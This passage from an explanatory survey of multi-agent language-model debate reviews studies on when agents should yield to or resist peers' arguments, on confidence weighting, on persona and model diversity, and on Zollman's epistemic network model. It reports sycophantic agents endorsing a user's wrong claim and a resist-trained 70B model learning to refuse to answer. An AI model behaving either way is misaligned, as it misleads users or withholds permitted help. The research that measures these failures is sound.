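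Assigned dissent is still useful when all the agents make the same mistake, as with the puzzle about the two circles, because none of them would sincerely object. But it helps only if the other agents can tell a good objection from a bad one.

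## Agents that yield to good arguments and resist bad ones

A general instruction to stand firm tends to lower both the rate at which peers correct an agent (b) and the rate at which they mislead it (h). To raise b while lowering h, an agent needs a signal, meaning information that favours a peer more often when the peer is right than when it is wrong.

Suppose every wrong agent faces a correct peer, every correct agent faces a wrong one, and agents give way whenever the signal favours the peer. If it favours 60% of the correct peers and 20% of the wrong ones, then b = 60% and h = 20%, and the exchange raises accuracy as long as fewer than three quarters of the agents start out correct. If it favours 60% of both, following it is no better than tossing a weighted coin.

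### Training on good and bad persuasion

One approach is to train agents on both examples in which they should give way and examples in which they should not. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, took their examples from conversations between two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, about quiz questions from TriviaQA. Both models first answered alone, because the second otherwise tended to adopt the first one's answer. They then took turns, each time writing several alternative replies under different prompts. The persuader's replies appealed to logic, emotion or its own credibility, while the listener's were either receptive or resistant. The alternatives formed a tree of possible conversations, each up to four turns long.

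The researchers gave each reply y the score

$$s(y) = \text{correct}(y) + \sum_{y' \in c(y)} s(y'),$$

where correct(y) is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 if it does not, and c(y) is the set of replies that directly follow it. For example, a reply that keeps the right answer and leads to two more correct replies scores 3. If an alternative reply at the same point gives in to a wrong answer and leads to one correct reply, it scores 1, and the training favours the first. Because the points add up, a reply that ends the conversation by accepting the right answer can score lower than one that prolongs it, which may favour resistance somewhat.

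Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had more examples of justified resistance than of justified acceptance, so they discarded some of the resistance examples to balance the two. They then trained models to give the better reply in each pair a higher probability than the worse one. For comparison, they also trained some copies only to resist and others only to accept.

In half of the test conversations, a model with the correct answer received an argument for a wrong one, and in the other half, a model with a wrong answer received an argument for the correct one. Each table cell gives accuracy in the first kind of conversation, then in the second.

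| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% / 65.6% | 27.1% / 59.2% | 54.5% / 61.5% |
| Accept only | 20.9% / 62.6% | 27.6% / 57.4% | 41.7% / 66.2% |
| Resist only | 64.7% / 22.4% | 54.7% / 19.4% | 50.7% / 13.7% |
| Balanced | 53.0% / 59.2% | 61.7% / 60.2% | 80.4% / 68.7% |

Training only to resist made all three models reject most corrections. It didn't even help the largest model keep correct answers, partly because that model learned in some training runs to refuse to answer. Balanced training gave every model its best overall accuracy, but mostly by making the models harder to mislead. The two Llama models accepted corrections more often than before, by about one point and seven points, but Mistral accepted them less often.

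In another test, the researchers told a model that they didn't think its answer was right and asked whether it was sure, without giving a reason. The untrained 70B model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%, while the accuracy of the model with balanced training barely changed, going from 73.2% to 73.4%.

To find out what the training had taught the 8B model, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried to predict when it would switch to a peer's answer. The probabilities the model assigned to its own answer and the peer's predicted its choice in 95.9% of cases. Adding how confident each message sounded, whether the peer was correct and how much the model's answers varied raised the accuracy only to 96.4%. In effect, the model had learned to compare the two answers and choose the one it found more plausible.

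This works because a model can often recognize a correct answer that it failed to produce. It fails when the model finds a wrong answer more plausible, as in the puzzle about the two circles. A model that finds 3 the obvious answer would reject a correct objection to it, and could also switch from 4 to 3 if it had started with 4.

The researchers also paired the 70B model with an untrained 8B model. Before training, the pair's accuracy on TriviaQA differed by 8.7 points depending on which model answered first. The model that answers first is also the first to read its peer's answer, so the stronger model could be persuaded to abandon a correct answer before it had influenced the weaker one. Balanced training of the 70B model largely removed this difference and raised the pair's average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2%. On StrategyQA, which tests multi-step commonsense reasoning, the trained pair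 scored 77.7% and 78.5% in the two orders. The untrained pair also reached 78.5% in its better order but only 73.2% in the other, so training helped mainly by removing the need to choose the right order.

### Learning to settle one's own disagreements

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained on data from conversations staged in advance. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead had a model practise on disagreements among its own answers while it learned mathematics. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward.

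For each problem, the model wrote eight solutions, and a program rewarded the correct ones. The researchers kept only problems on which some solutions were right and others wrong. They then chose two of the eight, presented one as the model's own earlier answer and the other as a peer's, and asked the model to work through the points of conflict. They instructed it to switch if the peer was right and to defend its answer otherwise. The program again rewarded correct final answers. In the version that worked best, the two solutions gave the model's most common and second most common answers, in random order so that the model couldn't learn to prefer the first.

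Liu and colleagues explain the expected benefit by extending Choi and colleagues' model, in which agents only count answers and their expected accuracy therefore stays the same. After reading its peers, an agent now also adds points of its own, which represent its private critique of their arguments. Let S be the total of its tally, m the number of answers it reads, k the number of points from its critique and a the expected number of these that go to the correct answer. If $p_{t-1}$ is its previous belief in the correct answer and each answer it reads adds one point, its expected new belief is

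$$\mathbb{E}[p_t] = p_{t-1} + \frac{a - k\,p_{t-1}}{S + k + m}.$$

An agent's belief in the correct answer rises on average only if the share of critique points going to that answer is larger than the agent's existing belief in it. Take an agent with a tally of 7 for the correct answer and 3 for a wrong one, which reads three answers and adds two points from its critique. If an average of 1.6 of those two points go to the correct answer, the agent's expected belief rises from 70% to 71.3%. If the average is only 1.2, its expected belief falls to 68.7%, even though most of the critique's points still go to the correct answer. The gains shrink each round as the tally grows.

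The table compares this training with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems. It shows average accuracy on four sets of test problems for a vote among five agents, before and after one round of debate.

| Model | Ordinary training, vote | Ordinary training, debate | Self-debate training, vote | Self-debate training, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8% | 33.6% | 34.1% | 35.8% |
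| Qwen3-4B | 52.8% | 52.9% | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2% | 53.6% | 56.7% | 61.6% |

Debate made almost no difference after ordinary training. Self-debate training made the agents' vote more accurate, and debate then added another 1.7 to 4.9 points. The 4B model changed wrong answers to correct ones more often on all four problem sets, and correct answers to wrong ones less often on three. Telling agents to stand firm doesn't produce both improvements. The extra training alone doesn't seem to explain the result, since a self-debate version with fewer training steps than the ordinary model still did better in debate, at 55.8%.

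The training signal comes from an answer key, so the method needs problems whose answers a program can check. The model's training in revising its answers carried over only weakly to other subjects. On a mixture of commonsense, medical and preference questions, debate lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 1.2 points on average and raised the accuracy of the model trained with self-debate by 0.2. On three of the four mathematics sets, accuracy rose in the early rounds of debate and then declined.

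### Weighting peers by their confidence

If agents also say how sure they are, their peers can give more weight to confident answers. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each agent rates its confidence in its answer from 0 to 10. Without further training, a model's stated confidence is usually a poor signal of whether its answer is correct, as it was for Bertalanič and Fortuna's Qwen agents after debate.

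Zhu and colleagues therefore trained agents with a reward proportional to

$$z \log w + (1 - z)\log(1 - w),$$

where z is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and w is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that is right with probability q has an expected reward of q log w + (1 − q) log(1 − w), which is highest at w = q. Overstating and understating confidence both cost it reward. The agents also earned a reward for giving the correct answer after reading their peers' answers and confidence scores, because an accurate number is of no use if its readers ignore it.

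To analyse the effect, the researchers again started from Choi and colleagues' tally, but had each agent add points in proportion to its peer's confidence instead of one point for every answer. Suppose three agents each have a tally of 7 to 3 in favour of the correct answer. If correct answers come with a confidence of 0.9 and wrong ones with 0.3, the expected belief in the correct answer rises from 70% to 73.0% after one round. If these confidences are swapped, it falls to 66.9%. Zhu and colleagues proved that this belief rises on average if higher confidence goes with a higher chance of being correct.

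But confidence has to separate right answers from wrong ones on the same question, and good calibration doesn't guarantee this. Suppose agents are right 90% of the time on easy questions and 50% of the time on hard ones. Agents that state 0.9 on the easy questions and 0.5 on the hard ones are perfectly calibrated. Yet on any one question they all state the same confidence, so a reader can use it to judge how much to trust the group but not to decide whose answer to adopt. When copies of a model share a tempting mistake, the wrong answer may even come with higher confidence.

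Zhu and colleagues also changed which answers start the debate. They sampled ten and kept five with as much variety as possible. This raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer from 79.2% to 91.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 74.2% to 90.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. But discarding duplicates also discards information about which answer was most common, so the agents depend more on recognizing the correct answer.

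With both changes, debate among five agents was about 2.4 points more accurate than an ordinary vote for Qwen and 2.5 points for Llama, averaged over eight test columns, some of which overlap. To isolate the role of confidence, the researchers trained other agents to choose the best answer without rewarding calibration. The confidence-trained agents did better in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 1.6 points on average. Confidence therefore seems to add a little to the benefit of training agents to select answers, though some of the individual differences are too small to mean much.

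### Supplying the right answer and checking it

Agents can't adopt a correct answer that nobody proposes, and a good proposal is wasted if the group can't recognize it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, separate these two problems. They call a question recoverable if at least one agent's first answer is correct but the majority is wrong. If H is the share of such questions, V the share on which the vote is right and N the share on which no agent is right, the gain from debate over the first vote is

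$$G = HR + NI - VL,$$

where R is the rate at which debate recovers the correct minority answer, I the rate at which it produces a correct answer that nobody had proposed, and L the rate at which it spoils a correct vote.

Suppose a group of agents votes on 100 questions. The vote is right on 70, wrong on 20 where a minority has the right answer, and wrong on 10 where no agent does. If debate corrects 40% of the 20 and 10% of the 10, but makes 5% of the 70 wrong, the net gain is 8 + 1 − 3.5 = 5.5 questions. If all agents gave the same answer to each question, no minority would have the right answer, and debate could help only by producing answers that no agent had given.

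To describe how a minority can win, Zhao and colleagues add evidence from checking to the tally. An answer gets one point for each agent that gives it, plus points for how well its reasoning stands up. Suppose four agents give the same wrong answer, one gives the correct answer and the model had no initial preference. The correct answer wins if checking gives it over three points more than the wrong answer. The researchers use the points to measure how much a piece of evidence changes the model's answer, in units of one additional peer's support. They do not claim that a language model keeps such a tally internally.

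In this model, a check raises belief in the correct answer only if it gives that answer a larger share of its points than the answer already has in the tally. A check that gives the correct answer 75% of its points therefore raises a belief of 40% but lowers one of 90%. This is one reason a checker that improves answers to hard questions may worsen answers to easy ones.

Zhao and colleagues made slightly different agents so that at least one would propose the correct answer to more of the questions. They added small random changes to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and chose agents that were right on different questions. For example, two agents that are right on the same 70 of 100 questions together cover only 70. Replacing one with an agent that is right on only 50 raises coverage to 90 if those 50 include 20 that the remaining agent gets wrong. Choosing agents by individual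 accuracy would miss this improvement. When the researchers had no answer key, they estimated coverage from agreement between answers instead.

These groups improved overall accuracy with two base models. In separate experiments, the researchers kept the proposed answers fixed and changed only the evidence for them. Correct evidence changed which answer the model chose, so its choice depended on more than the number of peers supporting each answer. But checking fails when the checker shares the mistake it is supposed to catch, and adding proposals then only gives it more chances to make an error.

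### What agents know about one another

Besides the answers and arguments themselves, an agent can use information about who gave them. In *Too Polite to Disagree*, Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) told agents which of their peers tend to be sycophantic, meaning that they agree with a user even when the user is wrong.

Six Llama and Qwen models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, discussed exam questions on five subjects. For each question, a user claimed that a wrong option was correct, and the agents had to say whether the user was right. They first answered alone and then saw one another's one-word verdicts over several rounds. To rank the models beforehand, the researchers asked each model a separate set of questions twice, once neutrally and once with a user's wrong claim. One score was the share of cases in which a model endorsed the claim despite answering differently when asked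 neutrally. In the discussion, the agents saw labels based on these scores, from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic".

With the labels, the majority's accuracy rose by 10.5 percentage points. The smallest Llama model gained 22 points. It also relied less on the other Llama model, which supplied 10% of the peer verdicts it switched to, down from 21%. On 15 other subjects, the same rankings raised the majority's accuracy by about 14 points.

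The experiment is seriously limited because the user was always wrong. An agent that rejected every claim would have scored 100%, so the design can't distinguish well-directed trust from a general increase in stubbornness. Kasprova and colleagues also found that sycophancy after the discussion fell by 8.8 points, but this is hardly separate evidence, since agreeing with the user was always an error. The resist-only models in Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' study would have done well on such a test.

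The wording of the prompt that introduced the labels may also have helped. It described a sycophantic agent as more likely "to validate the user's incorrect stance", which could lead agents to suspect that the user might be wrong. When agents saw the same explanation with random labels, sycophancy generally fell less than it did with the real rankings. This suggests that the rankings carried useful information, but the wording may account for part of the gain. Testing cases in which the user was right would have shown how much of the improvement came from better judgement.

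Batra and colleagues also tested how models respond when they attribute the same message to a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. The table shows how much each change multiplied the odds of the peer's answer relative to the agent's own, calculated from the shifts they measured.

| Change in the description | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
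|---|---|---|---|
| From ordinary person to professor | 1.08 | 1.01 | 2.21 |
| From poor to strong track record | 1.75 | 2.40 | 6.72 |

Track record mattered more than title in all three models. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description at all. This is sensible, because a record on similar questions is more direct evidence of reliability than a title. We can't tell whether the models responded by the right amount, because the records were described only as "strong" or "poor", without figures. A user who invents a good record for an unreliable agent will also make its mistakes more persuasive.

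The agents also favored answers labeled as their own, though the label carried no such evidence. In Batra and colleagues' debates, an agent's prompt contains its own previous response and those of its peers, each marked as such. The researchers swapped the texts so that a peer's response appeared as the agent's own and vice versa. This multiplied the odds that the agent chose the answer now marked as its own by 2.1 for Qwen, 3.0 for Llama and 3.7 for Gemma. Moving the text within the prompt without changing its label had almost no effect, with shifts 39 to 45 times smaller.

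The agents in these debates were copies of one model, so which copy wrote an answer didn't affect how likely it was to be right. An agent that favours answers labelled as its own is therefore being stubborn without regard to their merit. Anonymised debate, in which the prompt doesn't say who wrote each response, would remove this bias. It would also hide each peer's track record, so it suits copies of one model better than groups in which some agents are known to be more reliable.

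Even when a group contains a known expert, its members may not give the expert enough weight. Batra and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Pappu and colleagues that found this in self-organizing teams of agents. The agents Batra and colleagues tested responded readily to an explicit statement about reliability, so a user who knows which agent is the expert should probably say so in the prompt.

### Could the signal choose the answer without a debate?

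If a signal is good enough for agents to use in deciding when to give way, it might be simpler to collect independent answers and use the signal to choose among them. This would save the computation needed for a conversation and keep the agents' errors from becoming more correlated.

The objection is largely right for information about reliability. Suppose three agents with independent errors answer a question with two options. One is right 90% of the time and the other two 70%. If the two weaker agents disagree with the stronger one, its record gives odds of 9 to 1 for its answer, while their combined records give odds of (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1, for theirs. The stronger agent is therefore more likely to be right, and a program that has the three records can work this out without any discussion. A confidence-weighted vote would work the same way. Zhu and colleagues' main results compare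 their debates with an unweighted vote, so they don't show how much of the gain a weighted vote could have achieved.

The objection also applies to persuasion-balanced training. If two probabilities predict nearly all of a model's decisions to switch, a program could ask the model for both and choose the answer with the higher one. The peer would then contribute only a second answer, unless its argument changed the probabilities. When the trained 70B model answered first in its pair, the team's final accuracy on TriviaQA was also 2.1 points below that model's solo accuracy. A user who knew which model was stronger could have used it alone.

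Liu and colleagues' results allow a rougher comparison. Their self-debate training also made the model better at working alone. With the 8B model, one round of debate among five agents averaged 61.6%, while a vote among independent answers averaged 65.0%. The debate used ten responses per problem. The vote used 32 for each competition problem but only four for each MATH500 problem, where the two methods scored almost the same.

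When Zhao and colleagues gave voting and ordinary debate similar budgets, debate with Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% across eight sets of questions, compared with 71.6% for a vote among 20 answers. Most of that 3.2-point lead came from one set of 60 moral questions, on which debate scored 50% and voting 30%. On the other seven sets, debate led by an average of 0.8 points.

A more direct test is to apply the same final selection step to the agents' first answers and to their answers after a discussion. Zhao and colleagues report that the step was more accurate on the answers given after discussion. This is evidence against the strongest version of the objection, at least for their models and questions. Discussion can improve the signal itself, because one agent may identify the line where another's calculation goes wrong, and checking one line is easier than judging a whole solution unaided.

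It can also produce an answer that none of the agents gave at first. ChatGPT did this in Du and colleagues' download problem, although it might have reached the same answer if asked again without Bard's working.

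## Which differences between agents to keep, and for how long

Discussion tends to make agents' errors alike, so users may want to build differences into a group from the start. They can give the agents different personas, tasks, information or tools, or run them on different models. A difference helps the group find a correct answer only if it changes which answers the agents propose or which mistakes they make. If it changes only their wording, the group effectively has no more independent voters than a group of identical copies.

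### Different personas

Copies of a model often give the same answer even when they have a reason not to. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, gave pairs of agents open-ended tasks, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet, and in one condition rewarded them for giving different answers. With that reward, two copies gave the same answer 27% of the time, averaged over 16 models, compared with 3.5% for two people. Two agents choosing letters at random would match 3.8% of the time. The models often wrote that they should choose something obscure, but copies that reason alike may well choose the same obscure answer. Pairing different models reduced agreement, and so did giving the agents personas.

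A persona can therefore change what an agent answers as well as how it writes. *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026, a different Yao from the peacemaker study) tested how detailed the persona needs to be. Seven models answered 100 open-ended questions from real users, on subjects such as religion and the ethics of AI. Another model extracted the opinions from each answer, and Yao measured how much they differed in meaning. On most models, a one-sentence occupation, such as "You are an elementary school teacher", produced most of the increase in diversity that a 150-word life story did. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location to the occupation gave no consistent further gain and reduced diversity on some models.

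A wide range of opinions is useful in a simulated survey, but when a question has one correct answer, a wider range helps only if it includes that answer and the group recognizes it. For example, Du and colleagues' expert personas did not clearly improve accuracy.

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, examined whether agents with different personas deliberate better on political questions, which have no correct answer. The groups of five discussed topics that real citizens' assemblies had considered. Before and after the discussion, each agent rated a set of considerations, such as values and arguments, and ranked several policies. Flechtner scored the groups with the Deliberative Reason Index, a measure from political science. For two participants i and j, let $C_{ij}$ be the correlation between their ratings of the considerations and $P_{ij}$ the correlation between their policy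 rankings. The index is

$$\text{DRI} = 1 - 2 \times \text{average of } |C_{ij} - P_{ij}|,$$

where the average covers all pairs. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.8 but their rankings at only 0.2, the index for that pair is −0.2. If both correlations are 0.8, or both are −0.5, it is 1. People can therefore score highly while disagreeing about policy, as long as their disagreement about policy matches their disagreement about the considerations.

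To create the personas, Flechtner sorted real participants' survey answers into five clusters per topic and turned each cluster into a description of a person's values. This raised the average distance between the agents' initial survey answers from about 7.5 to 27.7, above the 18.8 for human groups. But the index fell by 0.058, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change, whereas it rose by 0.099 in the human assemblies. The agents came to agree more about the considerations but not about the policies.

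Flechtner concludes that the agents adjusted their considerations to fit their preferences. But the result would look the same if the agents had conceded some of each other's points and kept their policies. The experiment was a pilot with 60 discussions of three topics on two models, so it could have missed a modest benefit. It still shows that agents can start further apart than people without integrating their views as people do.

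### Different tasks

An agent assigned to object can introduce an argument that none of the other agents would have made, but this helps only if the others will change their answers in response.

In Qian's experiment, private instructions to oppose a peer greatly changed what the peer said but hardly affected its answer. The share of peers that replied with qualified disagreement rose from 25.7% to 76.0%, and the share that strongly agreed fell from 50.0% to 6.3%.

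Qian also measured changes too small to alter an answer. In separate tests, Qwen3.8-27B rated its agreement with its own earlier statement from 1 to 7, with 7 meaning complete agreement. Its average rating was 5.54 after an opposing argument written under the private instruction, compared with 6.76 after neutral filler text of about the same length. It agreed less strongly with its statement but kept its conclusion. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines, barely changed its rating.

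This stability may arise partly because an agent sees its own earlier answer. When Qwen had read only the question, it gave the option it then chose a probability of 45.9%, compared with 93.0% once the prompt also contained its answer and the start of the debate. The agents' apparent confidence could therefore come largely from having already given an answer.

### Why some agents yield and others do not

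In the turns that Qian sampled from two-agent debates, agents switched options 4.1% of the time when both ran on the same model, 5.2% when they ran on different models from one family, and 4.8% when the families were mixed. Switching was rare partly because, in most turns, the peer's previous message had agreed with the agent. This helps explain the apparent conflict with Hao and colleagues' experiment, in which GPT-4o often adopted its peers' answers. The table covers only turns in which the peer had expressed qualified disagreement, and shows how often the agent switched options, depending on how it described its own reply.

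| Agent's description of its reply | Same model | Same family | Mixed families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agreement with the peer | 100.0% | 100.0% | 55.0% |
| Qualified agreement | no data | 53.8% | 17.5% |
| Qualified disagreement | 1.9% | 3.1% | 1.8% |

Together, these rows imply that an agent facing disagreement switched options in roughly a quarter of cases when both agents ran on the same model, a little over a fifth when their models came from one family, and about 12% when the families were mixed. These estimates are rough because the top row contains only 16 to 20 turns per column, but they are much closer to the 29.3% conformity rate in Hao and colleagues' experiment.

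In groups that mixed model families, disagreement preceded about 26% of turns, compared with 12% when both agents ran on the same model, but agents in mixed groups were less likely to give way to it. These two effects roughly cancelled out, so a user who looked only at how often agents switched overall would conclude that the choice of models made no difference.

The questions also differed. Hao and colleagues selected exam questions on which GPT-4o's answers were already unstable, while Qian's survey questions were about opinions, and training may have given a model a settled view on some of them. On an exam question, an agent can also make a specific mistake, such as forgetting a fact or miscalculating, which a peer can point out.

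The studies also used different models, with Qian's agents running on reasoning models from 2026 and Hao and colleagues mainly using the older GPT-4o. The choice of model can matter a great deal, since the models Hao and colleagues tested differed widely in how readily they yielded.

Finally, Hao and colleagues' agents saw four peers at once, and many faced a majority that disagreed with them. Qian's two-agent debates had no majority to join. But debates among three agents produced no more change than debates between two, so group size alone can't explain the difference. Nobody has varied the questions, the models and the number of peers separately in one experiment, so we can't say how much each contributes.

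### Different models

Running agents on different models can change their answers before they interact. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026) compared the effect of different models with that of different labels, such as "mathematician" or "clinical physician". Groups of 48 agents judged whether medical statements were correct, such as "Terbutaline is indicated for the treatment of asthma". In each of ten rounds, an agent saw the labels of its neighbours in a network and how many of them agreed, disagreed or were unsure, but not their arguments.

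The researchers call these labels social roles, but they work as personas, since every agent had the same task. In some groups, all the agents ran on the same general-purpose Llama model and had random labels. Other groups also included specialists, which were versions of Llama further trained on subjects such as medicine, chemistry or computer security. All the models had 8 billion parameters, so differences in size can't explain the results.

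Savcisens and colleagues measured consensus as the share of agents that gave the most common verdict. Over the ten rounds, it rose by 3 to 4 percentage points with random labels alone and by 17 to 19 points with specialists in the group. The labels made agents revise their probabilities more, but often back and forth. Relative to the variation between runs, introducing specialists had an effect of 1.41 standard deviations, compared with 0.41 for introducing labels, which was not statistically significant.

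This comparison makes labels seem to matter less than they do, because 65% of the groups with labels alone agreed completely at the start and could not move closer. But that initial agreement also shows that calling copies of one model a chemist and a mathematician often left all 48 with the same verdict, whereas groups with specialists started with an average consensus of only about 70%.

About 30% of the specialist agents initially disagreed with the most common verdict, and the exchange removed more than half of this disagreement. The agents saw no arguments, so they couldn't have been responding to them. Matching the labels to the models' actual training had no detectable effect on how far the groups converged, which suggests the agents weren't responding to evidence of reliability either. Savcisens and colleagues measured consensus, not accuracy, so we can't tell whether the convergence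 corrected errors or spread them.

Models from different developers may also differ less than expected. In Flechtner's main study, survey answers in groups that combined several model families started about 9.5 apart on average, compared with about 6.5 for groups in general and 18.8 for people.

Different models usually also differ in ability, and adding a weaker model can lower accuracy. Suppose a strong agent is right 80% of the time on questions with two options, and two weaker agents are each right 60% of the time. Even if their errors are independent, a majority vote is right only 74.4% of the time, so the strong agent would do better alone. The vote is more accurate than the strong agent only if each weaker agent is right more than two thirds of the time.

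Wynn and colleagues tested such mixtures with GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which scored 82.6%, 55.6% and 34.0% alone on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Groups of three agents voted, debated for two rounds and voted again. The table shows the accuracy of the votes before and after debate, averaged over five samples of 100 questions.

| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
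| Three GPT | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Two GPT, one Llama | 74.8% → 74.0% | 82.6% → 81.0% | 93.6% → 94.6% |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| One GPT, two Mistral | 62.4% → 59.4% | 65.8% → 58.8% | 90.2% → 87.8% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
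| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

Much of the loss came before any debate. On MMLU, a vote among one GPT agent and two Mistral agents scored about 17 points lower than the GPT agent alone, and debate lowered the group's score by another seven. With two Llama agents instead, debate raised the group's score by three points on MMLU and more than four on GSM8K, but the group still didn't beat a single GPT agent on either benchmark.

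Debate lowered accuracy in single-model groups as well as mixed ones, so mixing models does not fully explain these losses. Accuracy fell in 15 of the 21 mixed cases, with an average loss of 2.0 points across all 21, and in six of the nine single-model cases, with an average loss of 2.5 points across all nine. In a group of three Mistral agents, accuracy on MMLU fell from 33.6% to 24.4%. Groups that combined only GPT and Llama gained 0.7 points on average. Weak members seem to have done more harm than diversity itself, although many of the individual differences are small compared with their standard errors of about one to four points.

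Wynn and colleagues also tried to protect correct answers by telling the agents that they would earn a point for each correct answer and should maximize their total. The agents were no less likely to abandon correct answers, and in many cases they abandoned them more often.

Mixing models can still help when the added model is strong enough. This seems to have happened when Yao and colleagues added a Llama 3.3 70B agent to two Qwen agents. To decide whether to include a second model, a user would have to know how accurate it is and whether it correctly answers questions the first gets wrong.

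### Different information and tools

All the agents in Qian's debates had the same prompt and no outside sources. In one case, an agent changed its answer after its peer pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the agent had not considered. Qian suggests that agents with different information, environments or tools would more often have something new to tell one another. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

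Having agents read different documents may make their majority answer more accurate. Suppose three agents each follow what a document says about a yes-or-no question, and any given document is misleading 20% of the time. If all three read the same document, they are all wrong 20% of the time. If they read separate documents with independent errors, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time, and all three are wrong only 0.8% of the time. If the documents all repeat one mistaken source, reading them separately does not reduce the risk of error in this way.

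Dividing the information can also make a question harder. If the answer depends on facts in all three documents, no agent can work it out alone, and a vote on their separate answers may be worthless. The agents would then have to share what they found, not just their conclusions, as in the earlier example of two agents who each saw one coin. An agent could still use what it read to correct another's mistake, but only if their messages include enough detail to check.

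A tool can provide information that discussion can't. In the concert example, checking both answers with a calculator would have settled the question, regardless of which agent sounded more convincing. But if both agents had relied on the same faulty program, their agreement would have provided no more evidence than a single calculation.

### Why a well-connected group can settle too early

Even a useful difference may disappear once agents share their results. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, studies the best time for this to happen in communities of scientists.

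Zollman's historical example is the search for the cause of stomach ulcers. Some researchers suspected bacteria, but in 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found none in their stomachs. Most researchers then dropped the idea. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that bacteria do cause many ulcers. Zollman argues that researchers might have found the answer sooner if fewer of them had known of the 1954 result, or if some had been more stubborn.

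In his model, each scientist chooses between two methods with unknown success rates. The scientist keeps a tally for each method and expects it to succeed at the rate

$$\frac{a}{a+b},$$

where a is the number of successes in the tally and b the number of failures. The initial tallies represent the scientist's prior beliefs. In every round, each scientist uses the method with the higher expected rate a fixed number of times. All of them then add their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to. If everyone comes to prefer the worse method, nobody tries the better one again, so no new evidence can correct the mistake.

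For example, suppose three scientists know that an old method works half the time but don't know that a new one works 60% of the time. Each starts with a tally of 3 successes and 2 failures for the new method, so they all prefer it and each try it twice.

If all three scientists share their results, they all see the same six trials. Two successes or fewer bring the shared tally to 5 to 6 or worse, and all three go back to the old method for good. This happens 17.9% of the time. If they don't share results, each scientist abandons the new method only after two failures, which happens 16% of the time. All three do so just 0.4% of the time, so at least one almost always keeps testing the better method.

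A completely isolated scientist who settled on the worse method because of unlucky results would stay with it forever. With a few links between scientists, a colleague's later successes can bring that scientist back to the better method. In Zollman's simulations, scientists who saw only the results of their two neighbours in a ring found the better method more often than scientists who all saw one another's results, though they took longer.

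Strong prior beliefs can also keep a group from abandoning the better method too early. If the three scientists start with a tally of 30 successes to 20 failures, even six failures in a row leave it at 30 to 26, so they continue with the new method. They can share everything without one unlucky round ending the search. When scientists have strong but different beliefs, some keep testing each method long enough to produce good evidence about both.

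Sparse links and strong beliefs together can keep a group from agreeing. Suppose a scientist expects the new method to fail, with a prior tally of 20 successes to 30 failures. If the method actually succeeds 60% of the time, changing this scientist's mind would take more than 50 trials. Ten colleagues who each run two trials a round would provide these in three rounds, but a single colleague would need more than 25. If that colleague also prefers the old method, neither of them tests the new one, and the scientist never sees the evidence. In Zollman's simulations, groups with both features disagreed indefinitely instead of converging on the better method. He concludes that a group benefits from diversity that lasts long enough for a fair test and then disappears.

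Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor replied in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) that sparse links help only when the problem is hard. They varied the model's settings and found the benefit mainly in small groups that collected little data per round and compared methods with similar success rates, so they consider reducing communication poor general advice. In other settings, misleading runs of results are too rare to justify isolating the scientists. In the example above, if each scientist ran 100 trials per round instead of two, the chance that the connected group would abandon the new method after the first round would fall from 17.9% to less than 0.1%.

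Zollman's model fits best when agents are choosing which experiment to run or how to fix a program because, as in the model, an approach that everyone drops produces no further evidence. It fits less well when agents debate an exam question, since they already have all the evidence they will get, but they can still abandon a correct answer before anyone has examined the argument for it. In either case, the model is a reason to be cautious about combining remedies. If agents first work separately, also telling them to resist their peers may keep them from using each other's results once they see them.

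### Starting apart and then talking

*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) examines how personas and communication patterns affect the variety of ideas a group produces. In each setup, agents wrote 1,000 proposals for AI research, 50 on each of 20 topics. The agents mostly ran on DeepSeek-V3.

They measured variety with the Vendi score, an effective number of distinct ideas. A program represents each proposal as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and calculates how similar every pair is. From the resulting table of similarities, it derives weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1 and show how the variety is spread over different directions of meaning. The score is

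$$\exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right).$$

The diversity score is 1 if all the proposals are identical, 2 if they split evenly into two groups with identical proposals within each group and nothing in common between the groups, and equal to the number of proposals if no two have anything in common. When human experts judged which of two sets was more diverse, their choice matched the score in 87% of comparisons.

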